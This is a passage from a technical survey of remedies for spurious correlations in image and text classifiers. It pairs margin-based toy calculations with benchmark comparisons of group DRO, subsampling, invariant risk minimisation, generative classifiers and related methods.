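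| 1 | 1.02 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Limit | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The weights lose their effect because $\omega e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln\omega)}$, so a weight of 9 is equivalent to subtracting $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, from the example's margin. That shift is large compared with a margin of 1 but small compared with a margin of 100. On separable data the margins grow without limit, so the effect of any fixed weight eventually becomes negligible.

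The same argument fits the finding in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, by Byrd and Lipton, that the effect of weighting fades during training. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs and weighted the two classes in ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. By the end of training, networks with different class weights agreed on 82% of test images on average, while networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed on 78%. The result held when 5% of the training labels were wrong, since the networks could still fit the wrong labels. Byrd and Lipton weighted classes rather than groups defined by a spurious feature, but the argument about margins still applies.

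In practice, training may end long before the weights stop affecting the predictions. People usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but in Byrd and Lipton's experiments its predictions under the more extreme weights took over 100 epochs to settle.

### When do early stopping and weight penalties help?

In the example, a classifier correctly classifies a new minority animal at core distance 1 only if the ratio in the table is below 0.5. With $\omega = 9$, the ratio stays below 0.5 until about $t = 3$. Without weighting, it is above 0.75 throughout training, so stopping early doesn't help.

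A penalty on the weights works similarly, because it keeps the margins small enough for the weighting to matter. Adding half the squared weight norm to the loss gives a ratio of 0.43 with $\omega = 9$ and 0.99 without weighting. If the penalty is a thousand times weaker, the ratio with $\omega = 9$ is 0.64, so new minority animals at distance 1 are on the wrong side again. Without weighting, the strong penalty is worse than no penalty, because its ratio of 0.99 is higher than the max-margin classifier's 0.75.

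In their paper on group shifts, Sagawa and colleagues found that a strong regularisation penalty lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 21.3%, and stopping early lowered it to 6.7%. The regularised networks could no longer fit every training image, and accuracy fell on the smallest group because that group hardly affects the average loss, which ERM minimises.

The kind of regularisation also matters. Byrd and Lipton found that a penalty on the network's squared weights restored some of the effect of importance weighting, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. This agrees with the argument about margins, because dropout doesn't penalise large weights. Batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals, also preserved some of the effect, for reasons they couldn't explain. They point out that when the squared-weight penalty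 is used, the effective strength of the importance weights depends on it, and there is no obvious rule for choosing the two together.

Nagarajan and colleagues suggest weight decay alone as a remedy for statistical skew, one that needs no group labels. They argue that it makes gradient descent approach the max-margin solution much faster. The four-point data give little support to this. With $p = 0.9$ and a penalty of $\lambda/2$ times the squared weight norm added to the loss, the minimising weights have a spurious-to-core ratio of 0.19 for $\lambda = 0.001$ and 0.09 for $\lambda = 0.000001$. Without a penalty, gradient descent reaches 0.17 at $t = 1{,}000$ and 0.08 at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. The minimum of the penalised loss reaches the max-margin direction only in the limit of a vanishing penalty, and it approaches that direction as slowly when $\lambda$ shrinks as unpenalised gradient descent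 does when $t$ grows.

### Removing majority examples

Subsampling discards random examples from the larger groups until every group is the same size as the smallest. It also needs group labels. Unlike weighting, it removes examples from the training set, so it can change the max-margin classifier.

Suppose that in the two-feature example we remove majority animals until the nearest one is at distance 4. The requirements become

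$$4w_{\text{core}} + 2w_{\text{sp}} \ge 1, \qquad 4w_{\text{core}} - 2w_{\text{sp}} \ge 1$$

and the solution is (0.25, 0). The classifier ignores the background and still gets the removed animals right, with a margin of 0.25 at distance 1.

Random removal won't match the groups this exactly. If the nearest remaining majority animal is at distance 3, the solution is (0.29, 0.07), and if it is at distance 5, the solution is (0.22, −0.06). The skew is small and can be in either direction, so averaging classifiers trained on several random subsets, as in last-layer retraining, should reduce it further.

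Subsampling also acts on memorisation, because it makes the minority group half of the data, so memorising that group would mean memorising half of the training examples. In their study of model size, Sagawa and colleagues found that larger models did better than smaller ones on the worst group after subsampling, but worse with reweighting. On CelebA, a large network trained on the 3.4% of images that remained after subsampling had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best reweighted network, which was small and used all the data. Their average errors were nearly the same, at 11.1% and 11.3% respectively.

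When Byrd and Lipton removed examples of one class, the network predicted the other class more often, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance.

Subsampling has the drawback of discarding data. ERM's average error on CelebA is only about 5%, so subsampling gives up accuracy on the common groups. It also can't help in the earlier example where the background depends on the animal, because group sizes don't affect the max-margin classifier there.

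### Scaling the margins of each group

Nagarajan and colleagues propose a different remedy for geometric skew, again without experiments. It multiplies the minority group's margins by a constant $c$ below 1 before finding the classifier with the largest smallest margin. A minority example then needs a true margin of $1/c$, so the minority group becomes harder to fit. In the two-feature example, the requirements are

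$$w_{\text{core}} + 2w_{\text{sp}} \ge 1, \qquad c\,(4w_{\text{core}} - 2w_{\text{sp}}) \ge 1$$

and the solution is

$$w_{\text{core}} = \frac{1 + 1/c}{5}, \qquad w_{\text{sp}} = \frac{4 - 1/c}{10}$$

With $c = 1/4$, this gives (1, 0), and the classifier ignores the background. With $c = 1/8$, it gives (1.8, −0.4), and the classifier relies on the background in the opposite direction. A majority animal at core distance 0.4 would have a margin of $0.72 - 0.8 = -0.08$, so the classifier would mislabel it.

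The example shows that $c$ can be too small, although Nagarajan and colleagues say it should be sufficiently small. The right value here is the norm ratio $\kappa$, which is 0.25. On real images, nobody can compute $\kappa$ directly, because that requires the core features on their own. One would have to choose $c$ by trying several values on held-out data with group labels.

The same method can handle features that depend on each other. In the earlier example with core values of 0.2 and 1.8, setting $c = 1/9$ changes the solution from (1, 1) to (5, 0).

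Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, show how to get this effect from an ordinary loss. Their loss for an example in group $g$ with margin $m$ is

$$\omega_g \ln\left(1 + e^{\iota_g} e^{-\Delta_g m}\right)$$

The loss adjusts each group $g$ with a weight $\omega_g$, an additive term $\iota_g$ and a multiplier $\Delta_g$. For a linear classifier on separable data, one can prove that only the multipliers affect the direction that the classifier's parameters approach as their norm grows. A multiplier of $c$ for the minority group and 1 for the majority group leads to the scaled-margin solution above. The weights $\omega_g$ and additive terms $\iota_g$ do not affect the limiting direction because each amounts to a fixed change in the margin, which becomes negligible as the norm grows.

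The multipliers have a drawback early in training. When all margins are zero, the gradient from an example is proportional to its multiplier, so a small $\Delta_g$ acts like a small importance weight and makes the minority group count for less. In the data with only the nearest animals, setting $c = 1/4$ raises the initial ratio of spurious to core weight from 1.23 to 1.75. The ratio then falls to 0.26 at $t = 1{,}000$ and eventually to 0.

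Kini and colleagues therefore recommend combining the multipliers with additive terms or weights, which help early in training. In the example, also giving each minority animal a weight of 36 keeps the spurious weight at exactly zero throughout training.

A ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds for 300 epochs reached a worst-group accuracy, averaged over ten runs, of 68.1% with the ordinary loss, 70.1% with additive terms, 75.4% with multipliers and 76.7% with both. The standard deviations were 2.2 to 2.6 points, so the gain from additive terms is within the noise but the gain from multipliers is not, as the theory predicts for long training.

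The multipliers come from a formula based on group size, which gives about 0.29 for the group of 56 waterbirds on land. Group size is only a rough guide to how hard a group is to fit, so better multipliers may exist.

### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest loss:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

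Here $L_g(\theta)$ is the average training loss in group $g$. Sagawa and colleagues optimise it by keeping a weight $q_g$ for each group, with the weights adding up to 1. At each step, the algorithm:

1. samples an example and multiplies its group's weight by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the example's loss and $\eta$ a step size;
2. rescales the weights so that they again add up to 1;
3. takes a gradient step on the example, scaled by its group's weight.

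Unlike importance weighting, group DRO adjusts its weights during training according to the group losses. Sagawa and colleagues prove that for convex losses, some fixed set of weights would give the same solution, but finding those weights requires solving the group DRO problem first. For non-convex losses, such weights may not exist. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy was 66.4% with ERM, 64.8% with weighting by inverse group size, and 77.7% with group DRO.

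Group DRO removes statistical skew from the four-point data. For any given weight norm, the larger of the two group losses is smallest when both groups have the same margin, so the spurious weight is zero.

Group DRO often does little on real images without strong regularisation. A large network can bring every group's training loss close to zero, which makes the ERM and group DRO objectives almost equal. With standard settings, both methods had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% on CelebA. Sagawa and colleagues say that group DRO brought no improvement in this setting, although their figures for Waterbirds show a rise from 60.0% to 76.9%. A strong weight penalty raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* extends its analysis to example weights learned along with the model, so adjusting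 these weights during training doesn't by itself avoid the problem.

Geometric skew is harder for group DRO to correct because the method uses only the training loss. When the data contain only the animals nearest the boundary, equal losses mean equal margins, which gives the direction (0.4, 0.3) whatever the penalty. The minority animals in training are easy to classify, so their loss does not reflect the harder ones that will appear later. In a larger dataset, the typical animals in the two groups look alike. A strong penalty makes the loss depend more on these typical animals and less on the few nearest the boundary, which should reduce the skew.

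Sagawa and colleagues also address the gap between training and test performance directly. On Waterbirds, the accuracy of group DRO with a strong penalty was 15.4 points lower in test than in training for the smallest group and 1.0 point lower for the largest. They therefore add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant to tune. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. The best value was $C = 2$. Setting $C = 4$ helped the small groups but hurt the large ones, much as the reliance reverses in the two-feature example when $c$ is too small.

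### Just Train Twice

All the methods so far except plain weight decay need group labels. Just Train Twice, a method from 2021, tries to infer the minority group instead. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, summarise the procedure:

1. Train a classifier with ERM for several epochs.
2. Select the training examples on which it has a high loss.
3. Show these examples more often and train a second classifier.

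The method depends on the first classifier learning the spurious feature before the core one. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* notes that this assumption had lacked a theoretical justification, and proves it for one kind of network and task. At the end of Phase Ib, that network's mistakes identify the minority group almost perfectly.

The assumption can fail in simpler cases. In the four-point data with $\mathcal{B} = 1$, the classifier never makes a mistake on the minority group, so there would be no misclassified examples to select. Selecting by loss would still work early on, since at $t = 1$ the exponential loss is 0.83 for minority examples and 0.36 for majority ones. But any mislabeled training examples will also have high losses, so the second classifier will be trained on more of them.

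Even if the first stage selects examples perfectly, the second stage only oversamples them. Oversampling can correct statistical skew, but it loses its effect on separable data if the second classifier trains to convergence.

A method can also use group labels indirectly, to tune its settings. When Li, Kumar and Pathak chose the settings without any group information and trained from random weights, Just Train Twice reached a worst-group accuracy of 32.9% on Waterbirds, compared with 32.2% for ERM.

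### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation, the method that Arjovsky and colleagues introduced, uses environment labels instead of group labels. It looks for a representation $\Phi$ of the input for which the same final classifier $w$ is optimal in every training environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_e L_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{w'} L_e(w' \circ \Phi) \text{ for every } e$$

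Here $L_e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. This problem is hard to solve, so the practical version adds a penalty to the ordinary loss. It multiplies the model's output by a number $s$ and penalises the squared derivative of each environment's loss with respect to $s$ at $s = 1$. The derivative is zero if no rescaling of the output would lower the loss in that environment.

In the opening regression example, the best weight for predicting $Y$ from $X_1$ alone is 1 in every environment. The best weight for $X_2$ alone is $2\sigma^2/(2\sigma^2+1)$, which is 0.952 for $\sigma^2 = 10$ and 0.976 for $\sigma^2 = 20$. The constraint therefore excludes $X_2$, even though $X_2$ gives a smaller error than $X_1$ in both environments. No other method described so far can reject an informative feature without being told which feature to balance.

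Invariant risk minimisation needs training environments in which the spurious relation differs. Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that, in their linear model, it can fail unless there are more training environments than spurious features.

Suppose there are two spurious features and two training environments. For cows, the features' averages are (1, 3) in one environment and (3, 1) in the other, with the signs reversed for camels and the same noise everywhere. The sum of the features then averages 4 for cows in both environments, so it looks like a core feature. But if the averages for cows are (−2, −2) in a new environment, the sum points to the wrong class. Adding a third training environment with averages of (0, 1) for cows would have revealed the problem, because the only weighted sum with the same average in all three has both weights equal to zero. However, images may have thousands of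 spurious features, and datasets rarely have more than a handful of environments.

For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a representation that almost satisfies the constraint in training but behaves like ERM on data that differ enough from the training environments. Adding more training environments doesn't necessarily rule this out.

The penalty is also weak on separable data. With the logistic loss, an example with margin $m$ contributes $m/(1+e^m)$ to the size of the derivative, which is 0.27 at a margin of 1 and 0.0005 at a margin of 10. If a network fits every example by a wide margin, the penalty is therefore close to zero whichever features the network uses. So the penalty should work on noisy tasks like Colored MNIST, at least while the network can't memorise the noise, but do little about geometric skew or memorisation.

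### Generative classifiers

An ordinary classifier learns the probability of a label given an image. A generative classifier learns how probable an image is given each label, then uses Bayes' rule to choose the label:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_y\; p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$$

Li, Kumar and Pathak built such classifiers from modern generative models. For images, they used a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures. They added noise to the test image many times, used the model to predict the noise under each possible label, and chose the label with the smallest average error. For text, they put a special symbol for the class at the start of each comment and trained a language model to predict the rest. To classify a new comment, they chose the symbol under which the comment was most probable. Neither method needs group or environment labels.

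Their argument is that an ordinary classifier can stop learning once the background has reduced its loss, while a generative model has to describe the whole image, including the animal. This addresses gradient starvation and the preference for simple features. They tested it on five datasets, including Camelyon17 and FMoW, a set of satellite images from different regions and years. The table compares accuracy on familiar data with accuracy on the worst group or on shifted data:

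| Dataset | ERM, familiar | Generative, familiar | ERM, worst group or shifted | Generative, worst group or shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 61.4% |

The generative classifiers did better than ERM in every shifted test. But they also had different architectures, so the training objective may not account for the whole difference. All the models started from random weights, which explains why ERM did so much worse on Waterbirds than the pretrained networks in other studies.

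The large gain on Waterbirds is also weaker evidence than it looks. Li, Kumar and Pathak plotted accuracy on familiar data against accuracy on shifted data for many training runs. On Waterbirds and FMoW, the generative classifiers followed the same trend as the ordinary ones and were more accurate on both kinds of data. They were more robust than their accuracy on familiar data would predict on CelebA, on CivilComments and perhaps on Camelyon17, where the results were noisy. On CelebA, an ordinary classifier trained on equal numbers of blond and non-blond faces came within half a point of the generative one. On CivilComments, the generative classifier did better on the worst group but lost almost 11 points on familiar data.

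Generative classifiers remove only some of the reasons to use a spurious feature. If the core feature is noisy, even a perfect generative model leads to the Bayes-optimal rule for the training distribution, which uses the spurious feature and, on Colored MNIST, would classify by colour.

A poor generative model can rely on the background even when the core feature determines the label. Linear discriminant analysis is one of the simplest generative classifiers, and it describes each class as a Gaussian cloud of the same shape. For two equally common classes, its weights point in the same direction as those from squared loss. In the earlier calculation with a core standard deviation of 0.5 and a background that agrees with the label 95% of the time, the background would therefore count for more than the core feature. A generative model that allowed only positive values of the core feature for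 cows and only negative values for camels would ignore the background. Li, Kumar and Pathak also report that either generative or discriminative classifiers can do better on Gaussian data, depending on the strength of the spurious correlation and the amount of noise.

### Matching remedies to mechanisms

None of the remedies that balance or rescale groups can fix entangled features. In the example where the classifier receives $x_{\text{core}}$ and the sum $x_{\text{core}} + x_{\text{sp}}$, the sum has the same sign as the label in every training example. The max-margin weights are a combination of the training examples, each multiplied by its label and a nonnegative number. The weight on the sum therefore stays positive whichever examples we keep and whatever margins we require. Group balancing also cannot fix feature contamination, because the background there is already independent of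 the label.

The table below covers the other mechanisms. "Proved" means a theorem or an exact calculation supports the entry, often only for a simple model. "Measured" means experiments support it, and "expected" means it rests on reasoning alone. Weighting, subsampling, margin scaling and group DRO need group labels, and invariant risk minimisation needs environment labels. The entries in the first row and for Just Train Twice assume training to convergence, except under statistical skew, where the benefit comes before convergence.

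| Remedy | Informative but unstable feature | Geometric skew | Statistical skew | Preference for simple features | Memorisation | Dependent features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting or oversampling | Helps small models (proved) | No effect (proved) | Removes it (proved) | Helps (expected) | No effect (proved) | No effect (proved) |
| Subsampling the majority | Helps (expected) | Helps (proved for Gaussian features) | Removes it (proved) | Helps (expected) | Helps (measured) | No effect (proved) |
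| Weight decay alone | No help (expected) | No help (proved) | Very little help (proved) | Unknown | No help (measured) | No help (proved) |
| Group-scaled margins | Unknown | Removes it at the right scale (proved) | Worse early in training (proved) | Unknown | Helps (expected) | Removes it at the right scale (proved) |
| Group DRO with strong regularisation | Helps (expected) | Helps if typical examples are alike (expected) | Removes it (proved) | Helps (expected) | Helps (measured) | No effect (proved) |
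| Just Train Twice | Unreliable with noisy labels (expected) | No effect (proved) | Helps if it finds the minority (expected) | Helps (expected) | No effect (expected) | No effect (proved) |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Removes it with enough environments (proved for linear models) | Little effect (expected) | Unknown | Unknown | Little effect (expected) | Unknown |
| Generative classifier | Still uses the feature (proved) | Helps with an accurate model (expected) | Helps (expected) | Helps (expected) | Unknown | Unknown |

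## Has any one remedy worked against all the failures?

In comparisons that test many methods under the same conditions, no remedy has beaten ordinary training on every dataset. These comparisons are more reliable than the results tables in papers that introduce a new method, because those tables often combine figures from different experiments. For example, *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) copies its baselines' results from the original papers where possible, so the baselines may have had more or less tuning than the new method.

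### A well-tuned baseline

In an early comparison, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) tested ERM and eight specialised methods on seven image datasets. Each dataset had several environments, and they trained on all but one and tested on the one left out. They gave every method the same networks and data augmentation, and tried 20 random choices of its hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). They ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

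The hyperparameters are hard to choose because data from the test environment aren't supposed to be available. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore compared three rules for choosing them:

| Data used to choose hyperparameters | ERM, average | Best specialised method, average | ERM, Colored MNIST | Invariant risk minimisation, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training environments | 67.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
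| Each training environment held out in turn | 63.8% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Images from the test environment | 68.9% | 69.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one percentage point under any of the rules. On Colored MNIST, however, invariant risk minimisation did almost 12 points better than ERM when test images were used to choose the hyperparameters. That advantage disappeared when images from the training environments were used instead. Colour usually predicts the label better than shape does in those images, so this rule favours hyperparameters that make the network use colour. A remedy can therefore counter the mechanism it was designed for and still fail because of how its hyperparameters are chosen.

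Most of these datasets also weren't designed to contain a spurious correlation. Some test whether a network trained on photographs can classify cartoons, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves question why it should be able to. Their result is strong evidence that researchers had underestimated ERM, but weaker evidence about remedies for spurious correlations. *ERM++* (2023) reported that with further tuning, ERM outperformed all recent specialised methods on the same benchmark.

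### Which kinds of shift have methods improved?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, compared 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, training over 10,000 models. They distinguish four ways in which the groups in training can differ from those in testing:

- **Spurious correlation:** an attribute, such as the background, goes with the label only in training.
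- **Attribute imbalance:** some attributes are rare in training.
- **Class imbalance:** some labels are rare in training.
- **Attribute generalisation:** some attributes in the test data never appear in training.

To derive these types, they split the probability of a label into three factors, where $a$ stands for the attributes:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

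Class imbalance changes the formula's last factor, and the other types concern the middle one. But if the core features determine the label, the middle factor is 1 for the correct label, whatever the background. The formula therefore describes reliance on an informative feature but does not account for geometric and statistical skew. Yang and colleagues classify datasets by their groups rather than by the mechanism of failure.

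For each method, they tried 16 random hyperparameter settings and repeated the best one with three random seeds. The table shows some of the worst-group accuracies when neither the training nor the validation data had group labels. In this setting, they chose hyperparameters by the accuracy on the worst class.

| Dataset | ERM | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
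| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 89.0% | 73.1% | 71.2% |
| CelebA | 57.6% | 73.7% | 68.3% | 48.3% |
| MetaShift | 82.1% | 81.4% | 83.1% | 82.6% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 41.7% | 75.8% | 74.7% | 60.4% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 63.8% | 64.1% | 65.1% |
| ImageNetBG (changed backgrounds) | 76.8% | 74.4% | 76.4% | 77.0% |
| Average over all 12 datasets | 59.9% | 66.2% | 64.5% | 60.1% |

None of the 16 alternatives with results in this setting matched or beat ERM on all 12 datasets, although some of the shortfalls are small enough to be noise. Last-layer retraining had the highest average of any method, but it beat ERM on only six datasets and did worse on the other six.

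Yang and colleagues conclude that existing methods help with spurious correlations and class imbalance but bring little or no improvement on the other two types of shift. Some of the gains on spurious correlations may come from correcting class imbalance. Without group labels, methods that normally balance groups balance classes instead, and both Waterbirds and CelebA have imbalanced classes. On MetaShift, the only dataset they list as having a spurious correlation and no other shift, the best method improved on ERM by only 3 points. But ERM already did well on MetaShift, which left less room for improvement.

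The experiments also varied which part of the network received balanced data. On the datasets dominated by spurious correlations, balancing the final layer's data raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points, while balancing the feature extractor's data lowered it by 0.3. Under attribute imbalance, balancing the final layer's data had no effect, but balancing the feature extractor's data raised accuracy by 1.1 points. A remedy that changes only the final layer is therefore unlikely to work against every failure.

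### Balanced classes with a harmful background

The background can cause errors even when the classes are balanced. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) used an image generator to make *Spawrious*, a benchmark of 152,064 pictures of four dog breeds against six backgrounds, with equal numbers of each breed. It has two kinds of correlation, each at three levels of difficulty.

In the one-to-one version, each breed has its own background in 97% of the images from one training environment and 87% of those from the other. The remaining images of every breed share a neutral background, such as a beach. At test time, each breed appears against a background that belonged to another breed in training.

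Balancing the groups can't remove this correlation. If half the bulldogs were in the jungle and half on the beach, a jungle background would still always indicate a bulldog, because no other breed appears there in training. The beach images would push the classifier to learn what the breeds look like, but the rule that a dog in the jungle is a bulldog would still hold for every training image.

The many-to-many version links pairs of breeds to pairs of backgrounds. In the hardest case, bulldogs and dachshunds are always on a beach in one training environment and always in snow in the other, while labradors and corgis are in the mountains or the desert. In the test data, the two pairs of breeds swap backgrounds. The feature "beach or snow" predicts the same pair of breeds in both training environments, so a method based on finding stable relations gives no basis for rejecting it.

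Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues compared six methods, using accuracy on held-out training-environment data to choose hyperparameters. They tried 20 random choices of learning rate and weight decay for ERM, and 10 choices of each other method's own settings. These are test accuracies for a pretrained ResNet-50, with the ResNet-18 average for comparison:

| Method | One-to-one, hard | Many-to-many, hard | Average of six versions | Average, ResNet-18 |
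|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.3% | 58.7% | 70.2% | 63.1% |
| Group DRO | 77.0% | 60.9% | 72.6% | 63.5% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 74.9% | 60.9% | 71.9% | 60.6% |
| CORAL | 79.7% | 68.0% | 77.5% | 70.8% |
| CausIRL | 80.4% | 68.9% | 77.2% | 70.5% |
| MMD-AAE | 72.7% | 54.4% | 70.2% | 71.9% |

The last three methods all penalise differences between the features of different environments. CORAL and CausIRL beat ERM by about 7 points on average with either network, so specialised methods can help when the data contain a deliberate correlation. But MMD-AAE was the best method with the smaller network and no better than ERM with the larger one. All the methods reached 98–99% accuracy on familiar data but lost a lot of accuracy when the backgrounds changed.

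Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues contrast the spurious correlations in their data with geometric skew, because theirs persist even when the classes are balanced. They overstate the difference, since balanced classes can still have unbalanced combinations of breed and background. In their data, the conflicting combinations are missing altogether, as in the four-point dataset at $p = 1$.

### Splitting the error into parts

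Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, measure why a method fails in a new environment. They compute four error rates for a trained network:

1. $e'_0$ is its error in the training environments.
2. $e'_1$ is the test error of the best final layer that one could fit to the test environments alone.
3. $e'_2$ is the test error of the best single final layer for the training and test environments together.
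4. $e'_3$ is the test error of the network's actual final layer.

The test error then splits into four parts:

$$e'_3 = e'_0 + (e'_1 - e'_0) + (e'_2 - e'_1) + (e'_3 - e'_2)$$

The first part is large when the model fails to fit the training data. The second is large when the representation doesn't separate the classes in the new environment, and the third when it separates them differently there than in the training data. The last is large when a suitable final layer exists but training didn't find it.

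On a version of Colored MNIST in which each environment gives the digits new colours, the second part was close to zero. The networks' features separated the digits within each environment, but the final layer didn't carry over to new environments, and the error was usually above 80%. One method, which penalises information about the environment in the representation, reduced the error to 9% at the right penalty strength.

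The same strategy did not work on Camelyon17, the tissue images from different hospitals. The second part of the error was the largest part for the networks that performed well, and making representations more alike across hospitals went along with worse separation of the classes at new hospitals. Greater similarity therefore seemed to do harm on Camelyon17, although it was needed on the other dataset.

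Galstyan and colleagues then kept a pretrained network fixed and trained only the final layer. ERM's error at the test hospital was 7.7%, compared with 28.7% for a network trained from random weights. They estimate that no final layer shared by all the hospitals could have got below 6.2%, so the final layer ERM trained added only about 1.5 points of error. The two networks also differ in architecture and pretraining, so the improvement can't all be attributed to freezing the features.

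### Several shortcuts at once

Most of these benchmarks vary one spurious feature, but an image can contain many. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built UrbanCars to study two together. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the car's class in 95% of training images, independently of each other. Neither matches in only 0.25% of the training images, or 20 of 8,000.

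"A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma" reports that many existing methods reduced reliance on one shortcut but increased reliance on another. It also identifies a shortcut that nobody had planned, a Chinese watermark that appears on many of ImageNet's carton images. Adding a similar watermark to every validation image lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Larger models trained on more data were less affected, but they still lost accuracy. A remedy aimed at backgrounds wouldn't stop a model from relying on the watermark.

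Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains the trade-off with a linear model in which the features are independent given the label. A feature that matches the label with probability $\rho$ contributes $\ln\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$ to the margin when it agrees with the label and subtracts the same amount when it disagrees. Suppose this value is 3 for the car, 3.5 for the background and 1 for the object. When the car itself points to the right label, the margins are:

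| Background | Object | Ordinary training | After removing the object's correlation | After removing the background's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Agrees | 7.5 | 6.5 | 4 |
| Agrees | Disagrees | 5.5 | 6.5 | 2 |
| Disagrees | Agrees | 0.5 | −0.5 | 4 |
| Disagrees | Disagrees | −1.5 | −0.5 | 2 |

Removing the object's correlation makes the classifier fail on images where only the background is misleading, because the car outweighed the background only when combined with the object. The weight on the background hasn't changed, so a drop in accuracy on such images doesn't prove that the classifier relies more on the background than before. The worst margin still improves, from −1.5 to −0.5, and Alavi proves that removing more correlations never lowers worst-group accuracy in this model. Removing only the background's correlation makes the classifier correct on every group here,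 because the car outweighs the object.

The results on photographs were similar. On a version of Waterbirds with an added watermark, removing the watermark's correlation with the label lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. But worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 85.8%, and removing both the watermark and background correlations raised it to 98.2%.

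### A comparison from 2026

Alavi also compared methods on several of these benchmarks, using the same pretrained ResNet-50, the same optimiser and the last epoch of training. The new method in this comparison, MD-PEEL, looks for differences between images that the model finds difficult and images that it classifies confidently. It then edits the suspected shortcuts in the training images and retrains the model. ShortcutProbe is a 2025 method that doesn't need group labels. The figures are worst-group accuracies:

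| Method | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA | Spawrious, one-to-one hard | Spawrious, many-to-many hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.1% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 55.1% | 34.1% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 80.5% | 87.6% | 80.1% | 40.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 80.6% | 71.2% | 49.8% | 53.7% | 26.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.2% | 86.9% | 89.9% | 71.9% | 44.1% |
| ShortcutProbe | 85.6% | 88.5% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 32.7% |
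| MD-PEEL, known edits | 93.5% | 94.1% | Not available | Not available | Not available |
| MD-PEEL, generated edits | 80.0% | 72.0% | 42.8% | 73.2% | 46.5% |

Group DRO and last-layer retraining beat ERM on all five, but both use group labels, and neither reached 50% on the many-to-many task. ShortcutProbe did very well on UrbanCars but no better than ERM on Spawrious. MD-PEEL had the best results on Waterbirds and UrbanCars when it could choose from the exact operations used to build those benchmarks, which real users wouldn't have. With generated edits, it did much worse on both and slightly worse than ERM on CelebA. The CelebA test, however, retrained only the final layer on a subset of the data. These results come from a preprint whose sole author was testing their own method, so they need independent confirmation.

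### Why training data alone can't identify the spurious feature

General remedies also have a theoretical limit. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) shows that no method can learn stable features from data without environment labels unless it adds assumptions or further information.

Suppose features A and B each match the label in 90% of training examples, independently of each other given the label. Either could be the animal's shape, with the other being the background. At test time, the shape still matches the label in 90% of examples, but the background matches it in only 10%.

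The training data have the same distribution in both worlds, so they give a training algorithm no information about which world it is in. In the first world, A is right and B wrong in 81% of test examples, while B is right and A wrong in 1%. These two figures are swapped in the second world. In the remaining 18% of examples in each world, the two features agree and are right half the time. Any classifier's accuracies in the two worlds therefore add up to 100%, so they average 50%. A classifier that follows A, for example, gets 90% in the first world and 10% in the second. More training data of the same kind wouldn't raise that average.

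If we assume that the core feature determines the label, and only one feature matches every training label, that feature must be the core one. This is why easy-to-learn tasks with minority examples avoid the problem in principle. But the same assumption would lead us to the wrong feature if the core feature were noisy and the background happened to match every label.

### What does extra information add?

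In the two-world example, a second training environment would help if B matched the label in only 70% of its examples while A still matched in 90%. If both percentages stayed the same, it wouldn't help. As with invariant risk minimisation, the training environments have to differ in the relation that will later change, and in the hardest version of Spawrious they don't.

Group labels identify the feature to balance, but they protect only against reliance on that feature. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the labelled attributes may not be the shortcuts a model uses.

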